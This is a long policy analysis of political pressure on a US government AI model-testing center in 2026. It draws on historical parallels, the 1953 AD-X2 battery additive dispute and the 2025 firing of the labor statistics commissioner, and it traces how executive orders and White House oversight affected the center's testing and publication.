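President Trump's dismissal of Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, is a clearer example of an official losing a job over findings. McEntarfer led the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the part of the Labor Department that publishes the country's monthly employment figures. She had more formal protection than the center's director. The Senate had confirmed her 86 to 8 in January 2024, and the law gave the post a four-year term, although it also allowed earlier removal.

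On August 1, 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and its estimate for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. Trump ordered McEntarfer's dismissal that day and said the figures had been rigged to make him and Republicans look bad.

The revisions were unusually large, but revising the figures was routine. The bureau first publishes its estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied. Over the next two months, it adds late replies and updates its adjustment for seasonal changes in hiring. A small error in total employment can greatly change the monthly gain. The revisions removed 258,000 jobs, which was about 0.16 percent of the roughly 160 million on American payrolls but almost nine-tenths of the growth the bureau had first reported for May and June.

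The White House supported its accusation by publishing a list of earlier revisions. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said the president wanted his own people at the bureau so that the figures would be more reliable. The bureau had announced a downward correction of 818,000 jobs in August 2024, more than two months before the election, but Trump claimed it had hidden the correction until after the vote.

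None of this was evidence of rigging. If the bureau had wanted to embarrass Trump, it would have had little reason to publish strong figures for May and June and correct them later. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed as commissioner in his first term, said the accusation had no basis. He explained that commissioners do not collect the data and see the estimates only after staff have finished them. Falling response rates were a problem for the survey and a reason to improve it, but they did not show that anyone had falsified the results.

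Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, to take over the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Antoni had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report until the bureau fixed its methods. Economists on the left and right questioned his qualifications, and the White House withdrew the nomination on September 30. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist on the bureau's staff.

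After the firing, the bureau kept publishing unwelcome figures under its deputy commissioner, William Wiatrowski. The next report, on September 5, showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss of 13,000. This suggests the firing did not immediately change the statistics. Many employees work on each release, the methods are public, and the bureau announces its publication dates well in advance, so anyone who altered or withheld a jobs report would have trouble hiding it.

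The AI center has few of these safeguards. It has no fixed publication schedule, keeps some of its tests private and relies more on its evaluators' judgment. A new director who wanted a model to look safer could ask evaluators to give it fewer attempts at a difficult hacking task, and outsiders might never learn that the method had changed.

### What the remaining officials learn

Firing one official can influence others who never receive an order. After McEntarfer's dismissal, other statistical officials knew they could be fired for publishing an accurate but disappointing number. They could reduce that risk without falsifying anything, by delaying a difficult study, describing a result more cautiously or avoiding a subject on which the president had already taken a position.

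Burns had barely started, if he had started at all, so his removal could not have been a punishment for a test result. It is more likely to discourage good candidates from applying. The center needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for a few companies. A researcher at Anthropic might decide it is too risky to move to Washington for a job that could disappear within days. Someone at another company might worry that their employer will be the next to fall out with the administration.

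Staff can infer much less from Fall's departure because there is no public explanation for it. Some may know more than Commerce has disclosed. Others may guess, and even a wrong guess could make them more careful about what they test or write. AP's anonymous sources feared repercussions for current staff, so at least some people close to the center thought speaking openly was risky.

The next director will also know how quickly Burns lost the job. A confident director with other career options might still defend an unwelcome finding. But a Secretary can choose someone less likely to do so, and a candidate who expects to disagree with the administration may not accept the job. NIST's predecessor faced this kind of pressure openly in 1953, when the Commerce Secretary forced out its director after the agency's scientists found that a commercial battery additive did not work.

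## The battery additive case of 1953

The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was called until 1988, tested a few commercial products for other government agencies, and in 1952 its tests for regulators cost only about $25,000. One of the products was AD-X2, a powder for car batteries. Allen Astin, the Bureau's director, lost his job in 1953 over a dispute about AD-X2 but got it back within months. The case is the closest precedent for political pressure on the AI center, because the Commerce Department also oversaw the Bureau and a company objected to the Bureau's test results.

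### AD-X2 and its maker

A lead-acid battery produces current by turning material on its plates into lead sulfate, and charging reverses the reaction. If the battery stands discharged for a long time, the sulfate hardens into larger crystals and the battery becomes difficult to charge. Many companies sold additives that they claimed would fix this. The Bureau had tested such products since 1919 and had never found one that helped. In 1931 it issued a circular that dismissed them all without naming any brands.

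Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer from Oakland, California, began selling AD-X2 in the late 1940s. His consultant was Merle Randall, a respected retired chemistry professor. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, NIST's own history of the case, chemical analysis showed that the powder was almost entirely magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate (Epsom and Glauber's salts). The Bureau had already tested mixtures of these salts and found them useless. Ritchie insisted that his was different, and he had many satisfied customers.

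The customers may well have seen their batteries recover. Ritchie instructed them to clean the battery posts, top up the fluid and charge the battery slowly, and these steps can revive a weak battery without any powder. To find out whether AD-X2 added any benefit, someone had to give similar batteries the same care with and without it. Unlike the customers' testimonials, the Bureau's tests included this comparison.

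The Bureau's first tests of AD-X2 itself were small. George Vinal, who ran the battery work, tried it on two batteries in January 1949 without telling anyone outside the Bureau. In a longer experiment, only one of the five batteries received AD-X2. But Vinal also had the results of an Army field test on 200 batteries, which showed no benefit. The Bureau ran further tests in 1950 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising.

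In August 1950 the Bureau broke its rule against naming brands and let its verdict on AD-X2 be published by the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that campaigned against misleading advertising. A new circular on additives followed in January 1951, and Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 over the year.

### Pressure from senators and a test on Ritchie's terms

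Ritchie had his distributors write to their senators, who forwarded the complaints to the Bureau. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024), 29 members of Congress had contacted the Bureau about AD-X2 by early 1952. The Bureau noticed that the complaints kept changing. The distributors first said the Bureau had refused to test AD-X2, then that laboratory tests were meaningless, and finally that only the Bureau's laboratory tests were meaningless.

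Astin, who had become acting director in October 1951, tried to settle the matter with a test that Ritchie would have to accept. Ritchie supplied the procedure, and the Bureau allowed him an observer. The Bureau put AD-X2 into half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. Afterward, a panel that included Ritchie's people examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. The electrical measurements showed no benefit either.

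Ritchie rejected the result because of a change to the procedure. He had wanted the testers to replace some of the acid with water whenever the fluid in a battery rose above a certain density. But AD-X2 made the fluid denser, so the testers would have diluted the treated batteries more often than the others, making the comparison unfair. Astin thought they had agreed on a higher limit, with the same dilution for every battery on a charging line. Nobody had put this in writing, and Ritchie called the change a "ruinous deviation".

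### Why the MIT test seemed to disagree

The staff of the Senate Select Committee on Small Business then asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for an independent test. Distillations' *Politically Charged* (2025) describes Harold Weber, the professor who led the test, as hired by Ritchie, but NIST's history describes him as an unpaid consultant to the committee. In December 1952 Weber reported eight differences between cells treated with AD-X2 and untreated ones. The committee issued a press release in which Keith Laidler, a chemist who had worked for Ritchie, said the tests gave "complete support to the claims of the manufacturer".

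MIT had tested the batteries under unusual conditions. It used very dilute acid, like that in a nearly flat battery. Most of its tests drew only 5 to 10 amperes, while starting a car took 200 to 300, according to the Bureau's account in *The Astin Case* (Physics Today, 1953). When the Bureau tried to reproduce the eight differences, it could confirm only that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. Ordinary mixtures of the two salts had the same effect, which undercut Laidler's suggestion that an impurity in AD-X2 made it special.

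The press release treated a detectable effect as a useful one, which was a more basic mistake than any errors MIT may have made in its measurements. MIT had not concluded that AD-X2 was worth buying. James Beattie, an MIT chemist, had written that he could not connect the effect with any benefit in normal use, but the committee's staff left this comment out.

### The fraud order and Astin's dismissal

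The Post Office, which could stop the mail of a business that used it for fraud, had also asked the Bureau to test AD-X2. Astin and seven colleagues testified at the Post Office's hearing in October 1952, which Ritchie chose not to attend. On February 24, 1953, the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to the senders, marked "Fraudulent".

By then President Eisenhower had taken office with a pro-business program. Many of Ritchie's distributors had written to the new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks. Weeks was also a director of a company that had bought a $1,300 replacement battery before its old one revived after treatment with AD-X2. At the request of Weeks and the Senate committee's chairman, the Postmaster General suspended the fraud order after three days.

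Weeks assigned Assistant Secretary Craig Sheaffer, a former pen manufacturer, to investigate. On March 4 Sheaffer ordered the Bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives. Within days, a Commerce official told the Bureau to burn its copies of the 1951 circular, but the department impounded them instead. On March 24 Sheaffer asked Astin to resign. The president could remove the Bureau's director at will, but no administration had ever asked one to resign.

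Weeks defended the decision before the Senate committee a week later. He said he was not a scientist and did not want to overrule a laboratory, but "as a practical man" he thought the Bureau had not been objective enough, because "they discount entirely the play of the market place". He argued that AD-X2 deserved a chance because customers kept buying it, and that government experts should not be able to ruin a small company unless they could show substantial harm to the public. This is a reasonable argument about when to prosecute a seller but a poor one against the test results, because customers could not know how their batteries would have performed without the powder.

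Weeks had a stronger case on procedure. The Bureau had asked the National Better Business Bureau, which had long campaigned against battery additives, for advice on a planned publication. It had also broken its own policy by naming AD-X2. These were good reasons for an outside review, and Astin had proposed one in writing on March 4 and suggested the National Academy of Sciences for it. Weeks dismissed Astin before any review began and withdrew the Bureau's reports on additives. By the federal task force's 2022 definition, this was probably political interference, because a political appointee had suppressed scientific findings without a scientific reason.

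### How Astin kept the job

The news broke on March 31, and scientific societies that usually avoided politics protested within days. By April 12, volunteers had sent out about 20,000 pages of material on the case, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Widespread Protests Force Delay of Astin Ouster* (1953). The American Institute of Physics warned Weeks that the apparent political firing would make it harder to recruit scientists into government. Eisenhower told reporters that he had not heard the accusation and trusted Weeks to be fair (*The President's News Conference*, 1953).

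As many as 400 of the Bureau's employees threatened to resign. The threat was most serious in the divisions that developed fuzes and guided missiles for the military. Their head, W. S. Hinman, warned that staff would accept the "very-high-salary offers" they often received from industry, and that losing them would set back the country's missile program.

Weeks also needed leading scientists to cooperate, because he had promised new tests of AD-X2 and wanted the National Academy of Sciences to judge the Bureau's work on it. The academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on at least temporarily. On April 17, the day before the resignation was due to take effect, Weeks announced that Astin would remain until an outside committee had reviewed the Bureau. He said their differences had "literally nothing to do with scientific evaluations or conclusions", which was hard to reconcile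 with his Senate testimony. Distillations credits Eisenhower with ordering the reversal, but NIST's much longer account does not mention such an order.

The Senate committee canceled its hearings, then revived them in June, according to Physics Today's *The AD-X2 Case* (1953). Its chairman, Edward Thye, repeatedly asked Astin how so many experienced businessmen could be wrong. Astin answered that a fleet owner's experience would mean something if the owner had treated half the vehicles, used both halves the same way and checked them every month. Most of the other witnesses favored AD-X2, but Weber testified that the MIT tests could not show whether it was commercially useful.

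Martin (2025), a historian of science, argues that Astin won over the skeptical senators personally, without ever convincing them about the tests. He was modest and kept to technical questions. The previous director, Edward Condon, had been an outspoken liberal and had resigned after years of attacks during the Red Scare, so a different director might not have survived. In August Weeks reinstated Astin permanently and moved the Bureau from Sheaffer, who soon resigned, to an official who had opposed the dismissal. Astin stayed as director until 1969.

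### The two reviews

The National Academy of Sciences committee, led by Zay Jeffries, a retired General Electric executive, reported in October 1953. It called the quality of the Bureau's battery testing "excellent" and found the data adequate to support the position that AD-X2 was without merit. It advised the Bureau to do no more tests.

One small experiment begun at the committee's request continued anyway. In July 1953 the Bureau had added AD-X2 to three of six batteries in its own power supply. After ten and a half years, the treated batteries had on average only 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones. Six batteries are too few to prove that AD-X2 did harm, but the results showed no sign that it helped.

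The academy's verdict did little to stop Ritchie. The Post Office had already canceled the fraud order in August, citing conflicting scientific testimony and a lack of proof that he intended to deceive. The FTC held 103 hearing sessions on his advertising, and its examiner decided that users' testimony offset the scientific evidence. The full commission dismissed the case in 1956. Ritchie did lose in 1960, after he began advertising that the government had tested and approved AD-X2. The scientists' victory in 1953 protected the Bureau's leadership but did not make other agencies accept the Bureau's findings.

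A separate review of the whole Bureau, led by Bell Telephone Laboratories president Mervin Kelly, changed it far more. His committee found that weapons work had grown too large and that the decline in basic research since 1950 was "tragic". On September 27, 1953, four weapons divisions with about 2,000 people moved to the Army and Navy. The committee also recommended that outside scientists review the Bureau every year and that the Secretary and the director share responsibility for decisions about commercial product tests. The aim was to keep the Bureau out of political disputes.

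The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products, which helped protect it because that work had caused the trouble. Through the AI center, NIST is again judging products from named companies, including some of the country's most valuable ones.

### Would the same defenses work for the AI center?

Outsiders could easily check the Bureau's work. Anyone could buy AD-X2 for about $3 a packet, and MIT ran its own tests without Ritchie's permission. The 1951 circular had sold for 15 cents for two years before Commerce withdrew it. But the department could still keep later results from the public. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), completed two days before Astin was due to leave, carried a notice that only Commerce could release it.

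Outsiders can also repeat the AI center's tests of DeepSeek's models, but not its tests of unreleased American ones. If a Secretary disputed one of those results, an outside committee could examine the center's records, but it might need security clearances and the company's consent.

The center has one scientific advantage over the Bureau. If it finds a dangerous ability in an AI model, it can demonstrate that ability with a single working example. The Bureau had to show that AD-X2 did nothing, and Ritchie could always answer that another procedure would reveal the benefit. The center has the same problem when a model appears safe, because a better test might still uncover a danger.

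Bronk's refusal was probably the most immediate reason for Weeks's retreat, but it worked only because Weeks had promised an independent review. The academy still exists and the law still gives NIST an outside visiting committee, but a Secretary who does not want a review can ignore both. Weeks had also explained his objections publicly, which gave scientists specific claims to answer, whereas Commerce said little about why the center's directors left in 2026. Astin had worked at the Bureau for 23 years when he was dismissed, so the colleagues and scientific societies defending him knew him. The center's recent directors had been there for a few months at most.

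The center's staff would find it harder to repeat the Bureau staff's threat to resign. Bureau scientists could find well-paid jobs in industry, as Hinman's warning shows, but few could expect many times their government salary, as some AI researchers can today. The center's staff can therefore leave more easily, but they are also more likely to leave one by one instead of staying to fight. The center also has far fewer people than the Bureau had. Its best leverage is the national security work it does for other agencies, which might object if that work stopped. Hinman's missile engineers gave the Bureau similar leverage in 1953, but the Bureau lost them to the Army and Navy that September.

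## Moving control to the White House

The AI center also began to lose its leading role in security work in 2026. In June President Trump gave the Treasury and two security agencies the job of measuring how well AI models can hack, and left NIST to advise them. By November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Congress passed no law to make either change, and none was needed, because no statute gives the center the job of testing AI models, and a president can generally divide work among executive agencies unless Congress has assigned it to one of them.

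### The contest between ONCD and Commerce

The dispute followed Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April. Anthropic said the model was better than people at finding flaws in software, which raised fears that unskilled hackers could use it against banks or the power grid. In response, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which has only a few dozen staff, proposed a large center for evaluating AI models under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. Commerce officials objected because their department already had a center for evaluating AI models.

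*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *Washington Post*, May 11) is the main account of the dispute. It relied on anonymous sources, one of whom called the dispute a "knife fight". Some in Commerce argued that their center had already built a robust testing system and hired experts with advanced degrees, according to *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (MEXC, 2026), a republished summary of the *Post* report. The intelligence agencies also had plenty of AI and cybersecurity experts.

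Several people outside the administration wanted both the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department to take part. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the National Security Agency (NSA) early access to the best hacking tools, but he also wanted a role for Commerce (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) pointed out that AI companies also worry about chemical and biological weapons, which are outside NSA's expertise. He concluded that intelligence agencies should help assess models but not control the whole process.

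Officials also disagreed about whether testing should be compulsory. One of the *Post*'s sources said some people in the intelligence agencies thought it should be. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested testing AI models before release much as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs. Within hours Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote publicly that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a third faction of pro-industry aides who opposed any regulation.

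Commerce had taken a pro-industry line under Trump, and the *Post* expected that intelligence agencies might examine security risks more closely, so moving the tests away from Commerce did not obviously favor AI companies. OpenAI was among those who wanted evaluations to stay with a civilian agency, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government.

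On May 5 the center announced its three new testing agreements, and by the end of that week the announcement was gone from NIST's website. The Next Web reported that the center's staff were told to remove the page but not why. The *Post*'s sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. Removing the page did not in itself cancel the agreements, but if the sources are right, Commerce could no longer decide for itself how to publicize the center's work.

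### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's former AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns about it. Trump signed a revised version on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the two texts. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the final order allowed up to 30.

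*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave two tasks with a 60-day deadline to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.

The agencies' first task was to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The order also required them to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

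The second task was to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can together choose which partners get the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

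The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, a developer that planned to release a model to banks and utilities on September 1 could give the government access from August 2, and might not sell the model to the public until later in the autumn. The developer can also offer less than 30 days or none, and the order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance.

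The order does not specify what happens if the government's testers need more time or disagree with the developer about a danger. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the developer could apparently go ahead anyway, though it might fear legal or financial retaliation. Ten days after Trump signed the order, before the classified tests could have been ready, Commerce's export control bureau directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Commerce had just lost the argument over testing, but it was the first department to restrict a model because export control law gave it a power that no testing agency had.

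### The NSA director's decision

The order does not make clear how much control NSA's director has over test results. The agencies must set the threshold and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence begins, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". This could mean the determination that a model is covered or that sharing an assessment is appropriate.

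BGR and Horizon adopt the first reading, as does Defense One (2026). The letter from Senator Budd's office adopts the second, under which the director decides when to share assessments. The first reading fits the wording better, because the order uses the verb "determine" for the threshold. But the choice may make little practical difference, because the process is classified, which would give security officials great influence over who saw the results under either reading. The order provides for sharing with developers and researchers, not with the public.

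NSA was also the best prepared of the three agencies. The Treasury had done little work on AI before Mythos. CISA had lost about a third of its staff and was on its third acting director, Horizon noted, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the resources and appropriate roles for developing the benchmark were still unclear. In August, after the 60-day deadline had passed, Defense One reported that NSA was helping to carry out the order.

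### What the order left to the center

The order never mentions the center. It gives the head of NIST a right to be consulted on the benchmark and the framework, but only through the Secretary of Commerce. In the May draft, the three agencies would have consulted NIST directly. The change added a political appointee to the only formal route through which NIST's experts could influence the tests. The order lists several officials to consult on the decision assigned to NSA's director, but not the Secretary or the head of NIST.

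Three days later Trump signed a companion memorandum on the use of AI for national security, which assigned work to the NSA, the Energy Department and others. The memorandum does not mention Commerce, according to Horizon. Some officials thought the June 2 order had created a new group to do what the center was already doing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources and summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The *Journal* called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

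The order still left the center with work to do. It covered only cyber abilities, so it did not transfer the center's tests for biological and chemical risks, and it did not cancel the center's agreements with developers. Lutnick had told the center to lead unclassified evaluations, which could in principle run alongside NSA's classified ones. NSA's AI Security Center was already working with the center on evaluations, according to reporting cited by Horizon, and in October Reuters still described the center as having a role in the administration's testing framework.

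This division of labor could work well. The center could measure a model's general skill at finding software flaws, and NSA could then test the model on classified problems that resemble real intelligence targets. But if NSA did not share its results, the center could report that a model was only moderately dangerous without knowing that a classified test had shown otherwise.

### Co-management and the October plan

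After the order changed which agencies led the tests, the management of the center's own staff changed too. In October, a senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and OSTP's head, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the center.

That would put the invitation around April, shortly before the *Post* described Commerce officials resisting ONCD's plan. The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick offered to share control in order to keep the center in the department. The Commerce official may also have wanted to make a loss of control look like Lutnick's idea. Budd's letter of June 26 is some indirect evidence for the invitation, because it asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center do its work and only copied Lutnick. But the *Journal* had already named Cairncross as one of the officials who ordered the center to pause its public reports,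 so Budd may just have been writing to the people in the news.

The Information did not name the three senior officials who were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. AP's November story, published by ABC News, was less specific, describing an informal arrangement with one White House office that AP did not identify. Its sources knew of "ongoing conversations", so the administration may not have settled the details.

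Neither story describes a formal transfer. AP still placed the center in the Commerce Department, and in November the center issued draft guidance through NIST. A lasting move would probably leave some public trace, such as a reorganization notice, new job titles or a change in who pays the officials. But an agency can lend employees to a White House office without moving their jobs, which might attract little notice.

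### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, after the order renaming AI and before the report about the three officials. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. The force reports to Trump and Wiles.

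Its stated job is to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States ahead. It is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Trump's announcement gave Clayton no stated authority over the center. Still, in May ONCD had wanted to put AI evaluation under the Director of National Intelligence, and by October the director was coordinating AI policy for the whole government. If Clayton asked for a test result or objected to one, the center's officials would find that hard to ignore.

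The formal steps in these changes are on the public record, but most press reporting on the center's management relies on anonymous sources.

| Event | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ONCD proposes a center under the Director of National Intelligence | By May 2026 | Unnamed sources, *Washington Post* |
| New agencies lead cyber benchmarking | June 2 | Published executive order |
| Lutnick invites Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the center | About April | One unnamed Commerce official, The Information |
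| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | Trump's public announcement |
| Plan to move three senior officials | October 12 | One unnamed White House official, The Information |
| Request to report informally to a White House office | By November 8 | Two unnamed former officials, AP |

The October and November reports support each other to some extent, because a White House official and two former government officials described similar changes to different news organizations. The White House official was defending the plan and so had no obvious reason to invent it.

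### What a second chain of command changes

Formally, the center's staff report to Raman, the acting director, and through him to the Commerce Secretary. If senior staff also report to the White House, three things could change.

More people could see a draft, and see it earlier. An evaluator might send a preliminary result to Cairncross's office on the same day as to Raman, or before. Early access would be useful if a new model could already break into government networks. It would also let political staff comment while evaluators were still deciding how to describe the result. An evaluator might soften a sentence after one phone call, even if nobody ordered a change.

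More people could also block publication. A report that once needed approval from NIST and Commerce might now need it from OSTP and ONCD too. Kratsios and Cairncross could stop a report without a formal veto, because few managers at Commerce would release one over a White House objection. The second reporting line could occasionally help the staff, who could take an alarming result directly to the president's cyber adviser if Commerce tried to bury it.

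Finally, outsiders might find it harder to learn who had intervened. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, including NIST. An agency can often withhold drafts and internal advice, but it must search for them, and a requester can challenge a refusal in court. The act covers OSTP but not the president's immediate advisers. Kratsios is both director of OSTP and an assistant to the president, so public access to an email about a test might depend on which role he was acting in when he wrote it.

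Records of the Super Intelligence Force may be even harder to get. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a presidential task force made up mainly of cabinet officers was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. A 1959 law also lets NSA withhold information about its activities. An instruction given by phone may leave no record.

Congress could still question some of the people involved. The Senate confirms the directors of OSTP and ONCD, and both can testify to its committees. In that respect they are more accountable than the center's director, whom the Secretary appoints alone. But presidents of both parties have resisted letting their closest advisers testify, and Wiles doesn't need Senate confirmation.

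### White House edits after September 11

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked under a similar arrangement after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The collapse of the World Trade Center had covered lower Manhattan in dust that contained asbestos, and EPA scientists were testing it. The White House had the agency clear its public statements through the National Security Council. An official at the White House Council on Environmental Quality also worked with EPA on the wording of its press releases.

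EPA's inspector general reported in 2003 that the environmental council had persuaded the agency to add reassuring statements and delete cautionary ones. One release dropped a draft sentence about higher asbestos levels in dust near Wall Street and instead said that air quality was no cause for public concern. On September 18, 2001, EPA announced that the air was safe to breathe, although the inspector general found that the agency did not have enough data to say so. National security concerns and the desire to reopen Wall Street had influenced the statements. White House officials defended their part as coordination during an emergency.

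Central clearance had a good reason, since contradictory statements from several agencies could have caused panic. But officials also used it to make the public message more comforting than the evidence justified, without changing any measurements. A White House office could do the same with an AI evaluation by changing its summary and leaving the scores alone.

The public learned of the edits because EPA's inspector general could compare the agency's drafts with the published releases. The Commerce Department's inspector general could make the same comparison for the AI center, as long as the drafts and the officials handling them stayed within the department. The Executive Office of the President, which includes OSTP and ONCD, has no inspector general of its own.

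### The arguments for and against the move

The administration's main argument is that coordination with Commerce was poor, and the events of the spring make this believable. But the White House caused part of the confusion, and it could have improved coordination by giving the center a clear role in the June order.

Access to classified intelligence is a stronger reason. Testers need to know which targets foreign hackers are pursuing and which techniques already work, or they may spend their time on harmless tasks. Budd wanted the center to keep publishing, but he also welcomed its cooperation with NSA. It is less clear why access to intelligence requires new managers, since NSA could share it with testers who had security clearances wherever they worked, and was reportedly already working with the center.

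It is harder to tell whether closeness to the president will bring the center more prominence and money, as hoped. The administration had proposed a large budget increase before the plan to move officials became public. Congress would still decide whether to provide the money, and some members might be less willing to fund a testing body they saw as an arm of the White House.

Critics fear that officials closer to the president will soften findings to benefit the AI industry or for political reasons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that some AI developers had made large donations to Trump or projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. The White House told AP that Trump had commissioned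 a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks co-chairs the council, whose members include technology investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia.

The shorter review period in the June order is the best-documented example of such influence. After Sacks objected, the government's maximum time with a new model fell by two-thirds. But Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, considered this a minor win for the technology industry because the rest of the order was nearly the same. The change was also a policy decision, which the president is entitled to make, and it did not alter a test result.

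None of these accounts documents the White House changing one of the center's findings. This is only mildly reassuring, because the center's pause in publishing has left outsiders with few recent reports to examine. To detect such changes, they would need to compare the evaluators' drafts with the versions that reached other agencies, as EPA's inspector general did after 2001. Nobody has published such a comparison for the center.

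## Stopping publication of test results

In May 2026 NIST removed a notice about the center's testing agreements from its website, and in June administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. The center continued its tests and still published some results, all from evaluations of Chinese models. Officials have mostly withheld what the government knows about American models.

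### The notice that NIST removed

The May 5 notice announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, a summary based on the notice, companies could let the center test versions of their models with reduced safeguards. The notice disappeared within the week. The *Washington Post*'s sources blamed "sensitivity" at the White House.

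Removing the notice kept very little information secret. News outlets had already reported the companies' names, and the center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been public since 2024. The existence of versions with reduced safeguards is slightly more sensitive, because a thief would prefer one of those to the public model. But in July the center disclosed that it had tested American models with their safeguards switched off.

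In early December, NIST's online list of the center's updates still omitted the notice. The list did include agreements with the General Services Administration and with OpenMined, a nonprofit, so NIST had not stopped announcing agreements altogether. The timing suggests that the notice was removed because it publicized Commerce's claim to the job of testing AI models while Commerce and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) were fighting over that job. This is a guess, since nobody has explained the removal on the record.

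### The June pause

On June 9, a week after President Trump signed his order on AI security, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. The *Journal* linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the paper only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

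The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and the administration has not published the instruction, so its exact scope is uncertain. It did not stop the testing. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that its work on frontier models was continuing as before. Nor did it stop all publication:

- On July 17 the center released a report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.
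- On July 23 it published a joint assessment with its British counterpart of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model only a week earlier.
- It later posted an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August.
- In the autumn, under its new name, it issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and its draft guidance on measuring uplift.

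The AP's statement, published by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. NIST's list has no report devoted to an American model since June. But the center's last well-known reports on American models were from late 2024, so the pause did not interrupt a regular series. The pause may have blocked reports the center was preparing, or officials may have stopped all reports and then made exceptions for Chinese models.

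These reports still include American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) named OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about seven and five months old by then. The text on Kimi K3 gives the results of the strongest American models only as a group average, without naming them, so readers can see how far ahead the American companies are but not whose model is best at hacking. In May, before the pause, the center had published a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by name.

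### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, was the first member of Congress known to have objected. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office (OSTP), Budd (2026) asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mainly on commercial grounds, saying that published results help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. His office's press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was firmer than the letter and left that qualification out of its headline.

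Within a month the center had published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Budd had praised this kind of report, so his letter may have helped get them published. The administration also had its own reasons to publicize the weaknesses of Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had directed the center to study.

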